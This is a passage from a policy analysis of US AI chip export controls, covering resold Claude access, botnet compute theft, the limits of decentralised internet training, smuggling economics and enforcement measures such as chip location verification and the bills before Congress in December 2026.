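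Lifting all US chip controls would not make Claude available in China, so resellers would still have customers. If Anthropic opened its service to China, customers who only wanted access would probably leave the resellers. Those who came for the discount might stay, and so might competitors who wanted to distil the model, since Anthropic would presumably still forbid distillation.

Prices support this distinction. A shortage raises prices, as with smuggled B300 servers, but resold Claude access can cost a tenth of the official price. The ban on Chinese users helps explain why they need a reseller, but resellers keep the price low by using stolen accounts, substituting other models and selling customers' data. The low price could attract buyers in any country.

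Chip controls may still contribute indirectly. If Chinese developers had more chips, they could offer better models or serve more people, and fewer customers would look for Claude. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 costs $4.20 per million tokens, according to the LessWrong discussion, so resold Claude costs less than twice as much, and the two compete for the same customers. A commentator there calls the resale market the "natural endgame" of American bans on AI for China. The commentator may be right, but doesn't separate the effects of limits on chips from those of limits on models.

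MiniMax's behaviour suggests that access to the best model mattered a great deal. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it. More chips would not have given MiniMax the new model's answers, though they might have helped it build a comparable model and need those answers less.

### Other explanations for the thefts

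Cryptocurrency prices, rather than American chip rules, could explain the mining botnets. When a coin's price rises, each stolen machine earns more, and slower machines become worth infecting. If this is the main cause, thefts should follow the price of Monero more closely than the dates of the chip rules.

Scarce chips could encourage the theft of computing power even without controls. Demand for AI has made computing time valuable everywhere, and a company that can't afford to rent it legally may look for cheaper, illegal access. Controls increase the incentive to steal in China by making compute scarcer there, but reduce it elsewhere by keeping Chinese customers out of some foreign data centres, which leaves more for everyone else. Rental prices in Asia dipped after the November rule, so a thief there may now earn slightly less from hijacked machines.

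Weak security probably best explains which servers attackers choose. PoeLLM also infected hundreds of servers running other software, including a PDF converter. Black Lotus Labs thinks AI servers attract attackers partly because their owners leave them open to the internet with known flaws. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign targeting Linux SSH servers* describes one that has infected poorly secured ordinary servers since at least 2023. As companies rush to install more AI software, AI servers will make up a larger share of the victims even if thieves don't care about AI.

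Chip controls could still have a small effect on theft, or a larger one later. Until November 2026, Chinese companies had little reason to buy stolen computing time, because they could legally rent chips abroad. If controls do cause theft, a good time to look for it is in the months after 17 February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends. Stolen GPU time should then appear for sale to AI developers in China at prices close to the legal rent, and some thieves should switch from mining to selling to those developers.

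## Can scattered or hijacked machines do the work of a data centre

A thief with thousands of hijacked computers, or a company with servers in a dozen cities, may control a lot of compute in total, but training a large model also requires the machines to work on the same weights and keep exchanging results. Volunteers have recently trained sizeable models over the internet, which gives some idea of what a botnet could do.

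### Why developers train large models in one place

In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each machine calculates how the weights should change, and the machines then average those changes so that all of them begin the next step with identical weights. The chips in a data centre do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

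Memory is the first obstacle outside a data centre. A 70-billion-parameter model has 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, but training also needs space for the latest changes, a more precise copy of the weights and a record of past changes. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter with a common training method, so

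70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

An Nvidia B200 has about 199 gigabytes of memory, so six of them could barely hold this, with little room left for the calculations. A good gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes holds about a fiftieth of it, and most home computers have less memory than that.

Developers get around the memory limit by splitting the model across several machines. In pipeline parallelism, one machine holds the first few layers and passes its results to the machine with the next layers, and so on. This creates more traffic between them, because every piece of data has to travel through the whole chain and back.

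Data centres can handle this traffic. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. A link of 50 gigabytes a second is 20,000 times as fast as a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

The machines in a data centre are also reliable. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one every three hours across the cluster, or about one every six years per chip. A home computer that its owner switches off every night drops out roughly 2,000 times as often as one of those chips.

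### Sending a model over a home connection

Suppose a machine has to send an update as large as the 70-billion-parameter model itself. There are eight bits in a byte, so at 20 megabits a second the transfer takes

140 × 10^9 × 8 / (20 × 10^6) = 56,000 seconds

or about 16 hours. If the machine compresses the update 150 times, the transfer takes about 6 minutes.

Six minutes is still too long for an upload that has to happen at every step. The next table shows the total upload time for a training run with 100,000 steps.

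| Method | Uploads | Time per upload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update at every step | 100,000 | 16 hours | about 180 years |
| Compressed update at every step | 100,000 | 6 minutes | about 14 months |
| Compressed update every 100 steps | 1,000 | 6 minutes | about 4 days |

These figures leave out the time each machine needs to download the others' updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) includes a similar calculation for a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek's V3. At 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI considers typical for home uploads, training without compressing the updates would take 5,000 years.

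Compression and less frequent updates can make the network traffic manageable, but they don't reduce the memory that training needs. A home computer with a 24-gigabyte GPU could send a compressed update for a 70-billion-parameter model in minutes, but holding the model during training would take at least 47 such GPUs.

### Training with little communication

The best-known form of low-communication training is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each machine or group of machines starts with the same model and trains it separately for many steps. They then average their changes, and each begins the next round from the new shared model.

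For example, a weight might start at 1.00. After 100 local steps, one group has moved it to 1.10 and another to 1.04, so both continue from the average, 1.07. Because the groups' weights diverge between averages, the result is usually somewhat worse than if they had shared updates at every step. The 2023 experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality.

Developers compress the updates mainly by rounding the numbers coarsely and sending only the largest changes. Each machine stores the part it didn't send and adds it to the next update, so small changes to a weight in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

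The loss of quality grows with the number of separate groups. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight reduced quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result. Nobody has tested this at 10,000 groups, so the real penalty could be quite different.

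Google has developed the method mainly to link its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports simulations with eight data centres in which the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. In a real test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 for conventional training. But even 0.84 gigabits a second is 42 times the speed of the home connection in the example, and each site had a large number of Google's own AI chips.

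*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation links several sites it controls. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines without a central coordinator. Most large experiments outside Google fall in between, since a company usually runs the software and decides who may join.

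### What willing participants have achieved

Volunteers were pooling home computers to train AI models before DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an early project that took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken a standard eight-GPU server more than three months. More recent projects are much larger. The table compares three of them with Marin, an open project that trains its model in a data centre.

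| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | about 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | About 60 contributors at a time, mostly with consumer GPUs, plus the organiser's machines | 3 × 10^22 |
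| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion | 792 data-centre GPUs | 2.7 × 10^24 |

#### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest of the three internet runs. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then lost 70 seconds to communication, or 5.5 per cent of the total time. The training run for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, lost 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training, or 18 per cent.

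The improvement came largely from compressing updates by a factor of more than 146. That factor assumes the uncompressed updates used four bytes per number, so each compressed update was still about 2 gigabytes. At the paper's stated upload limit of 110 megabits a second, sending 2 gigabytes would take 143 seconds, twice the reported pause. The limit may have applied to each GPU rather than each participant, in which case the connections were far faster than a household's.

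The finished model did well against older models of its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B scored 65.6 per cent after training on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and it beat the newer model by more than 3 percentage points on three of the other six tests. Training over the internet can also go badly. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

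Two other papers are more cautious about scale. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, found promising results mainly for models with a few billion parameters. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) tested models with up to 1 billion parameters and predicts that training one with 70 billion will require new strategies rather than larger versions of the present ones. Covenant-72B was much larger than the models in those results, but each participant brought a powerful server that could hold the entire model. Pooling such small pieces of data centres is much easier than pooling home computers.

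#### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is a better test of weaker machines. Its developer, Pluralis Research, barred almost all data-centre GPUs and split the model into seven stages, so no contributor had to hold all of it. Without compression, a small batch of text would have produced 671 megabits of traffic between one stage and the next. The team redesigned the model to need only about a hundredth of that.

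The run lasted 40 days, and 330 machines contributed at some point. For each unit of computing power available, the system processed 63 per cent as much text as a conventional H100 cluster. That is impressive for machines on ordinary internet connections, but Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which supplied about 30 per cent of the computing power. It also put four more of its machines in each of the five middle stages.

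The contributors' computers weren't typical home machines either. Each needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a fast connection. Half of them had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, which suggests they were workstations or rented servers.

Pluralis also limited the run to about 60 contributors at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got in. Adding machines to the slowest stage would have increased the speed, but the organisers decided against it because the extra copies might have drifted apart and slowed the model's progress.

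#### The gap to current frontier training

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet at the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models of the time. Covenant-72B was still in training then. Marin is far from the largest run of 2026, but it uses more than five times as many operations as Covenant-72B. It should take about three months, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). It runs on 11 of Nvidia's 72-GPU systems, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

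The leading companies work at a much larger scale still. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. If each of Covenant-72B's roughly 136 GPUs used 2 kilowatts, including its supporting equipment, they would need about 270 kilowatts, less than a three-thousandth of a gigawatt.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used in frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, which appeared about 15 months earlier. That is growth of about fivefold a year, which would not close the gap.

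Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't prevent much larger training runs over the internet. But it doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips, and it doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade.

Low-communication training is therefore most useful to someone who already has good chips in several places. Kryś and colleagues think it could weaken rules based on the size of a single cluster, as does Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant.

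### Why a botnet is worse than a group of volunteers

A botnet operator has to use whatever machines get infected. Most ordinary computers have no GPU suitable for AI, and their ordinary processors add very little. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at its peak. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the GPUs supplied 94 per cent of the project's computing speed. By that estimate, one GPU did as much work as about 270 ordinary processors.

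Volunteers also leave, and in the Pluralis run they stayed for an average of about three and a half days at a time. But they had chosen to take part and generally left their machines running, and 106 of the 208 addresses admitted were later admitted again. The owner of an infected computer, by contrast, switches it off, restarts it or starts a game without knowing that anyone else is using it.

A chain of machines makes this worse. If a 70-billion-parameter model is spread over 47 GPUs and each has a 99 per cent chance of being available, all 47 are available only 62 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, that falls to 9 per cent. Pluralis avoided this by having about 15 machines for each middle stage, so that another could take over if one dropped out. A botnet would need similar reserves, which would take many times the minimum of 47 good GPUs.

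Owners may also notice that their machines have been hijacked, because a gaming GPU at full load uses several hundred watts, heats the room and runs its fans loudly. Hijacked cryptocurrency mining is just as noticeable but can still be profitable if each machine lasts only a few days, whereas a large training run needs a stable group of machines for months.

Finally, a botnet operator can't trust every result. Open projects have the same problem and put a lot of effort into dealing with it. The Covenant-72B project tested whether updates improved the model, and on average used only 16.9 of the 24.4 submitted in each round, partly because it kept some participants in reserve. In smaller tests for the Pluralis project, training got worse when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in the averaging, and recovered only after the failing machines were removed.

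### How much a botnet could compute in a year

A rough upper estimate of a botnet's output is

operations per year = machines × usable speed × time online

Suppose 10 per cent of the machines have a usable GPU, and each GPU is available for eight hours a day and performs 10 trillion useful operations a second. Folding@home's GPUs averaged about 8 trillion. Newer GPUs are faster, but training over the internet leaves them idle much of the time. The other 90 per cent would add only about 3 per cent to the total, so the estimate leaves them out.

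A thousand times the largest training run done over the internet in 2025 is about 6 × 10^26 operations. Another year of fivefold growth brings the estimate for a current frontier model to about 3 × 10^27.

| Infected machines | Operations per year | Share of a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 (the reported size of PoeLLM) | 4 × 10^22 | 1/84,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10^24 | 1/2,900 |
| 1 million | 1 × 10^25 | 1/290 |

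Even the million-machine botnet would need almost three centuries to match one frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta can train at about 3 × 10^20 operations a second, so it could do a year of the botnet's work in ten hours.

The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if all million machines had a usable GPU, the botnet would need 29 years. But 10^25 operations is about 20 times as much computing as Covenant-72B used, so the total alone doesn't rule out a useful model.

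Memory and coordination are more serious problems. If each machine trained its own copy of the model, a 24-gigabyte GPU could hold at most 1.5 billion parameters. Training a model that small wouldn't require a botnet. At 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, it would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, which eight H100s could perform in a day or two. If the botnet split a larger model between machines instead, it would run into broken chains and slow connections. If the penalty for using many separate copies grows as Epoch AI's calculation suggests, 100,000 copies would waste about eight-ninths of the work.

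Hijacked servers in data centres would be much more useful than home computers because they have better chips and connections. But to repeat Covenant-72B, a thief would need about 17 servers with eight B200s each. Training took around 80 days by the paper's figures, and the owners of such servers watch them closely or rent them out, so they would probably notice long before the training finished.

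A botnet is therefore very unlikely to train a leading model with present methods. It could in principle train a small model, but its operator could download a better one.

### Running and adjusting finished models

Scattered machines are much better at running a finished model than at training one. To run a model, they need to hold only its weights, without the extra data that training keeps, so a 70-billion-parameter model fits on six 24-gigabyte GPUs instead of 47. They also exchange far less data. A model of Covenant-72B's design passes 8,192 numbers from one layer to the next for each token. At two bytes each, that is about 16 kilobytes, which takes 7 milliseconds to send at 20 megabits a second.

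The delay between machines then matters more than the amount of data. If six machines are connected in a chain and each link adds 28 milliseconds, the median delay in the Pluralis run, the model can produce about five tokens a second. BigScience's *Petals*, a system for sharing home GPUs, has achieved a similar speed, running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at up to 6 tokens a second. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take between five and six minutes, and a current model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need more than two hours.

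Smaller models avoid even this delay. A 24-gigabyte GPU can hold one with about 10 billion parameters, and thousands of machines can each run a separate copy without exchanging data. If a machine goes offline, the operator loses one answer and can send the request to another machine. This is probably the most practical AI work a botnet could do.

Fine-tuning a finished model takes more memory than running it but much less compute than training it from the beginning. The Covenant team fine-tuned its model on 14.8 billion tokens, just over 1 per cent of the text in the original run. It did this separately from the internet network, which suggests a job this small didn't need the network. Petals also lets users fine-tune models on shared home GPUs, and Epoch AI mentions experiments with models of up to 20 billion parameters over slow connections.

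Reinforcement learning falls between training and running a model. Many machines can work on practice tasks separately and send back their attempts, while a smaller central group updates the weights. The separate machines can keep using a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that produced the attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether using scattered machines caused this. Prime Intellect trained the successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

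## Which enforcement measures close a channel, and which move demand to another

Botnets and volunteer networks can't replace a data centre, so a Chinese developer that needs a lot of compute still has to smuggle chips, rent them or buy Chinese ones. Tougher enforcement can make smuggling less profitable, but it doesn't reduce the developer's need for compute. A measure's effect therefore depends partly on how easily the smugglers' customers can switch to rented or Chinese chips.

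A smuggler's profit depends on the price in China (P), the cost of getting the goods there (c), the chance of getting caught (p) and the further penalty (F). Rearranging the break-even formula gives the chance of getting caught at which smuggling stops paying:

p = (P − c)/(P + F)

The table gives this chance when the smuggler's cost is 100.

| Price in China | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 500 | Penalty of 1,500 |
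|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| 190 | 38% | 13% | 5% |
| 500 | 73% | 40% | 20% |

Enforcement that makes smuggling unprofitable in a calm market can fail in a shortage. A B300 server cost about 1.9 times as much in China as in the United States in April 2026, and at least five times as much by November. With a penalty of five times the US price, the authorities would have had to catch 13 per cent of smugglers to remove the profit in April, but 40 per cent in November. If they catch smugglers only after the buyer has paid, the smugglers no longer risk losing the server, and the figures rise to 18 and 80 per cent.

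### More inspectors and money

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, of which about $55 million went to enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in three reported cases. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's budget by 64 per cent, to $313 million, for fiscal 2026.

A few months earlier, the same administration had withheld $20 million of the agency's emergency funding. Democratic senators said this was 10.5 per cent of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (April 2025).

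A summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists a proposed $414.2 million for BIS, more than twice its 2025 budget. But the committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on 12 November. If enforcement kept its 2025 share of the budget, it would get about $119 million, still less than the profits from those three cases.

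More inspectors raise the chance of getting caught, provided they check more than the machines' outward appearance. An inspector who switches the machines on, or arrives without notice, is much harder to fool with dummy servers like those prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case.

CNAS expects extra enforcement funding to pay for itself, because several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million. That seems plausible when the offender is a large company with U.S. assets, but less plausible when it is a shell company or a fugitive. Two of the four defendants in the Supermicro case are fugitives.

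Penalties are already rising while government training for exporters has slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In *Mind the Gap*, also for CSIS, Powers (2026) warns about the resulting burden on companies that want to obey the rules. Small exporters with no export lawyers suffer most, because mistakes now cost more and advice is harder to get.

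Smugglers who face more inspectors in Malaysia can move to a country with fewer, much as the refrigerant trade did. Extra money for BIS is therefore most useful if the agency can move its inspectors as quickly as smugglers change their routes.

### Notification of each export and resale

CNAS also suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever a controlled AI chip leaves the United States, moves to another country or changes owner. BIS could then look up a chip's serial number and find its last declared owner. Ansari points out that current export controls assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale but give them no way to do so.

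A chip register mainly raises a smuggler's chance of getting caught later. If a company declares 8,000 chips and no resales, an inspector knows how many to expect in its data centre. The register also raises the smuggler's costs, because the front company must keep real premises and consistent records for as long as officials might check them. But a smuggler can still send chips to China without reporting it, so the register works only if someone checks it against the chips actually in the data centre.

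The paperwork would be a small burden for a cloud company that buys thousands of chips at a time, but a larger one for small resellers and owners of second-hand chips. BIS already gets much of this information in the five countries where the November rule requires a licence, so notices would add the most new information in places such as Japan and Germany. Buyers who wanted to avoid the register would probably look for chips sold before it began.

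### Rewards for whistleblowers

A smuggling scheme needs people to order, store, repack and ship the servers, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. It has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, so CNAS infers that the penalties totalled $7 billion to $22 billion. On the same terms, a $200 million penalty for chip smuggling would earn the informant between $20 million and $60 million, which is probably more than a warehouse manager could make from the scheme.

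Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10 per cent if five people know (1 − 0.98^5) and 64 per cent if 50 do. Rewards for reporting therefore threaten large schemes much more than small ones. The Supermicro scheme allegedly involved executives, brokers, an auditor and a logistics firm.

CNAS also proposes letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. A well-informed employee could then sue even if BIS had no staff to take up the case.

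Lawful companies would face some mistaken or malicious accusations, but they wouldn't need to file or install anything. The financial programme may not transfer perfectly, because many people who know about chip smuggling work for small firms in Asia, where an informant may fear local retaliation more than a bank employee in New York would.

Smugglers would probably respond by working in smaller groups of people who trust each other. These groups would move fewer chips at a time, so buyers who want to train large models would lose the most.

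Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bipartisan bill for such rewards in April 2025. It isn't one of the three export-control bills that Congress was about to vote on in December 2026.

### Chips that can prove where they are

Location verification would let a chip's owner show from a distance that the chip isn't in China. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank paper, found that the most promising methods measure signal delay. Satellite positioning works badly because forgers can fake GPS signals and real ones often don't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

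#### From a delay to a distance

A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and measures how long the reply took. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity this way, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

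No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the delay includes the journey in both directions,

maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds / 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It is probably within 400 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds.

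A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be in the next building or up to 3,000 kilometres away, perhaps in Guangzhou. Every extra millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign, adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. Repeated tests and several landmarks help, and officials can send an inspector to a chip that never replies quickly.

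*The Chip Security Act*, a paper by FAI, a think tank that supports mandatory tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometres) for locating chips. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. Fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them.

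#### What could defeat the test

A computer in Malaysia can't answer for a chip in China by forwarding the question, because the extra distance would delay the reply, but it could answer directly if it had the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key. They propose instead to identify each GPU by small differences in its hardware, and their method recognised up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small tests.

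Even if smugglers could extract keys from thousands of chips, doing so would add to their costs. A well-funded state agency might be able to do it, but a trader repacking servers in a rented warehouse probably couldn't.

#### What it does to the smuggler's calculation

Location checks make smugglers more likely to be caught, though usually after the chips have reached China. CNAS notes that officials would learn which devices had gone missing and which exporters were responsible. If a front company planned ten shipments of 100 servers and the 800 chips in the first shipment stopped responding to checks, the supplier could refuse the other nine. This would make repeated bulk diversion much harder, but it would do less to deter a group that makes one shipment and then disbands.

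The smuggled chips would keep working, because the Chip Security Act, the main bill on tracking, doesn't require a mechanism that disables them. CSET points out that a location check also can't reveal who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia would pass every location check while a developer in Shanghai trained a model on it. Location checks therefore push demand from smuggling towards rental, which the November rule on remote access then has to control. Other buyers would turn to Chinese chips or modified gaming GPUs.

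#### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia introduced tracking software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States must use it. The tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It assesses location from server data and communication delays (*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, EconoTimes, 2026).

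Those 100,000 GPUs equal about half a per cent of the AI chips that designers had shipped by late 2025. Their owners also chose to install the tool, which a smuggler would not have done. The new requirement therefore matters more than the number of chips suggests, but Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of the chips it covers or a penalty for refusing. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports the signed identity checks only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. Engineers have demonstrated location checks on the older H100, so this limit may reflect Nvidia's choice rather than what older chips can do.

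#### Privacy, security and trust

Besides location, Fleet Intelligence reports how busy each GPU is, how much power it draws and whether its memory has faults, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. An operator might not want an American company to know this, especially if American officials can ask for the data. Nvidia has published the code that runs on customers' machines, so operators can see what it sends, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data. A simple delay test would need only the chip's identity and a time.

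Nvidia has also objected to mandatory tracking on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the bill prohibits such features. But the text it quotes only establishes that the act doesn't require a mechanism that hinders the chip, without forbidding one. Having a server answer timed questions doesn't create a backdoor, though any new firmware can contain bugs that attackers might exploit.

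Chip tracking seems to be more feasible than the industry suggested. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in technical talks, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia did not put in writing or confirm.

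Foreign governments may worry about depending on hardware that reports to the United States. Malaysia is building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology, according to a headline in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI. A country with two suppliers can more easily refuse one supplier's conditions, though Malaysia's reasons may have nothing to do with tracking.

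### Duties on chip makers and distributors

Sellers know their customers better than BIS does. CNAS wants chip companies and distributors to investigate buyers more thoroughly, require any firm they supply to do the same, and report these efforts to BIS. Senator Tom Cotton's version of the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

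These duties raise a smuggler's costs, because a front company needs a more convincing history before anyone will sell to it. They also expose the seller to penalties for ignoring obvious warning signs. Without that risk, a seller has little reason to ask questions, because it earns the same from a diverted server as from an honest sale.

The alleged Supermicro scheme got past such checks because senior managers wanted the orders. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as to the chief executive, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). This would help if the pressure to accept orders came from senior management. Nvidia announced the post three days before Huang had to answer senators' questions about smuggling, and had not yet filled it.

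Some of the burden of enforcement falls on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get chips. Tracking could benefit lawful buyers if BIS approved their licences faster in return.

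Buyers who fail one seller's checks will try another, so the duties have to cover distributors and resellers as well as Nvidia. They also have to cover chip factories. Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS. That is more than four times Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, though each Huawei chip was probably less powerful.

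### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress was close to enacting some of these measures in early December. The annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), included three export-control bills when it appeared on 8 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes what they would do.

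| Bill | Main provisions | Channel it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, covers remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block other licences | Legal sales and rental |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of advanced chipmaking machines | Chinese chip production |

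None of the three was law on 9 December. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the package that day, before final votes in both chambers. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Congress was expected to pass it within days. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

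The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its supporters hope. In the forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, reviews the version a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department require either timed signals or "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman objects that owners can prepare for a periodic audit, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this objection. The March text also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final version does the same, new exports may not need either measure until the end of 2027.

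The AI Overwatch Act would change less at first, because Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial. It would mainly stop a president from relaxing that rule. The power to block other licences could reduce legal supplies of the H200, which would give smugglers more customers. This would have little effect for now, because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

### Does tighter control speed up Chinese chipmaking?

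Critics argue that the controls strengthen the Chinese chip industry. When Nvidia's chips become scarce or risky to buy, Chinese companies turn to Huawei, which can spend the extra revenue on better products. According to Techkoll, Huang has argued that China should have access to earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on them. Nvidia would profit from that policy, but the argument could still be right.

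Outsiders would also see less, because Nvidia's software can locate Nvidia's chips and BIS can question Nvidia's customers, but neither method would reveal anything about Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre. Ansari adds that some stronger checks, such as tamper-resistant counters that record how much computation a chip has done, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If China could make good chips of its own by then, checks built into American chips would miss much of China's compute.

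Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing wants independence from foreign chips whatever Washington does. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, already aimed to replace imported chips. China has also refused H20s and H200s that Washington had approved, which supporters take as evidence that it is not content to depend on Nvidia.

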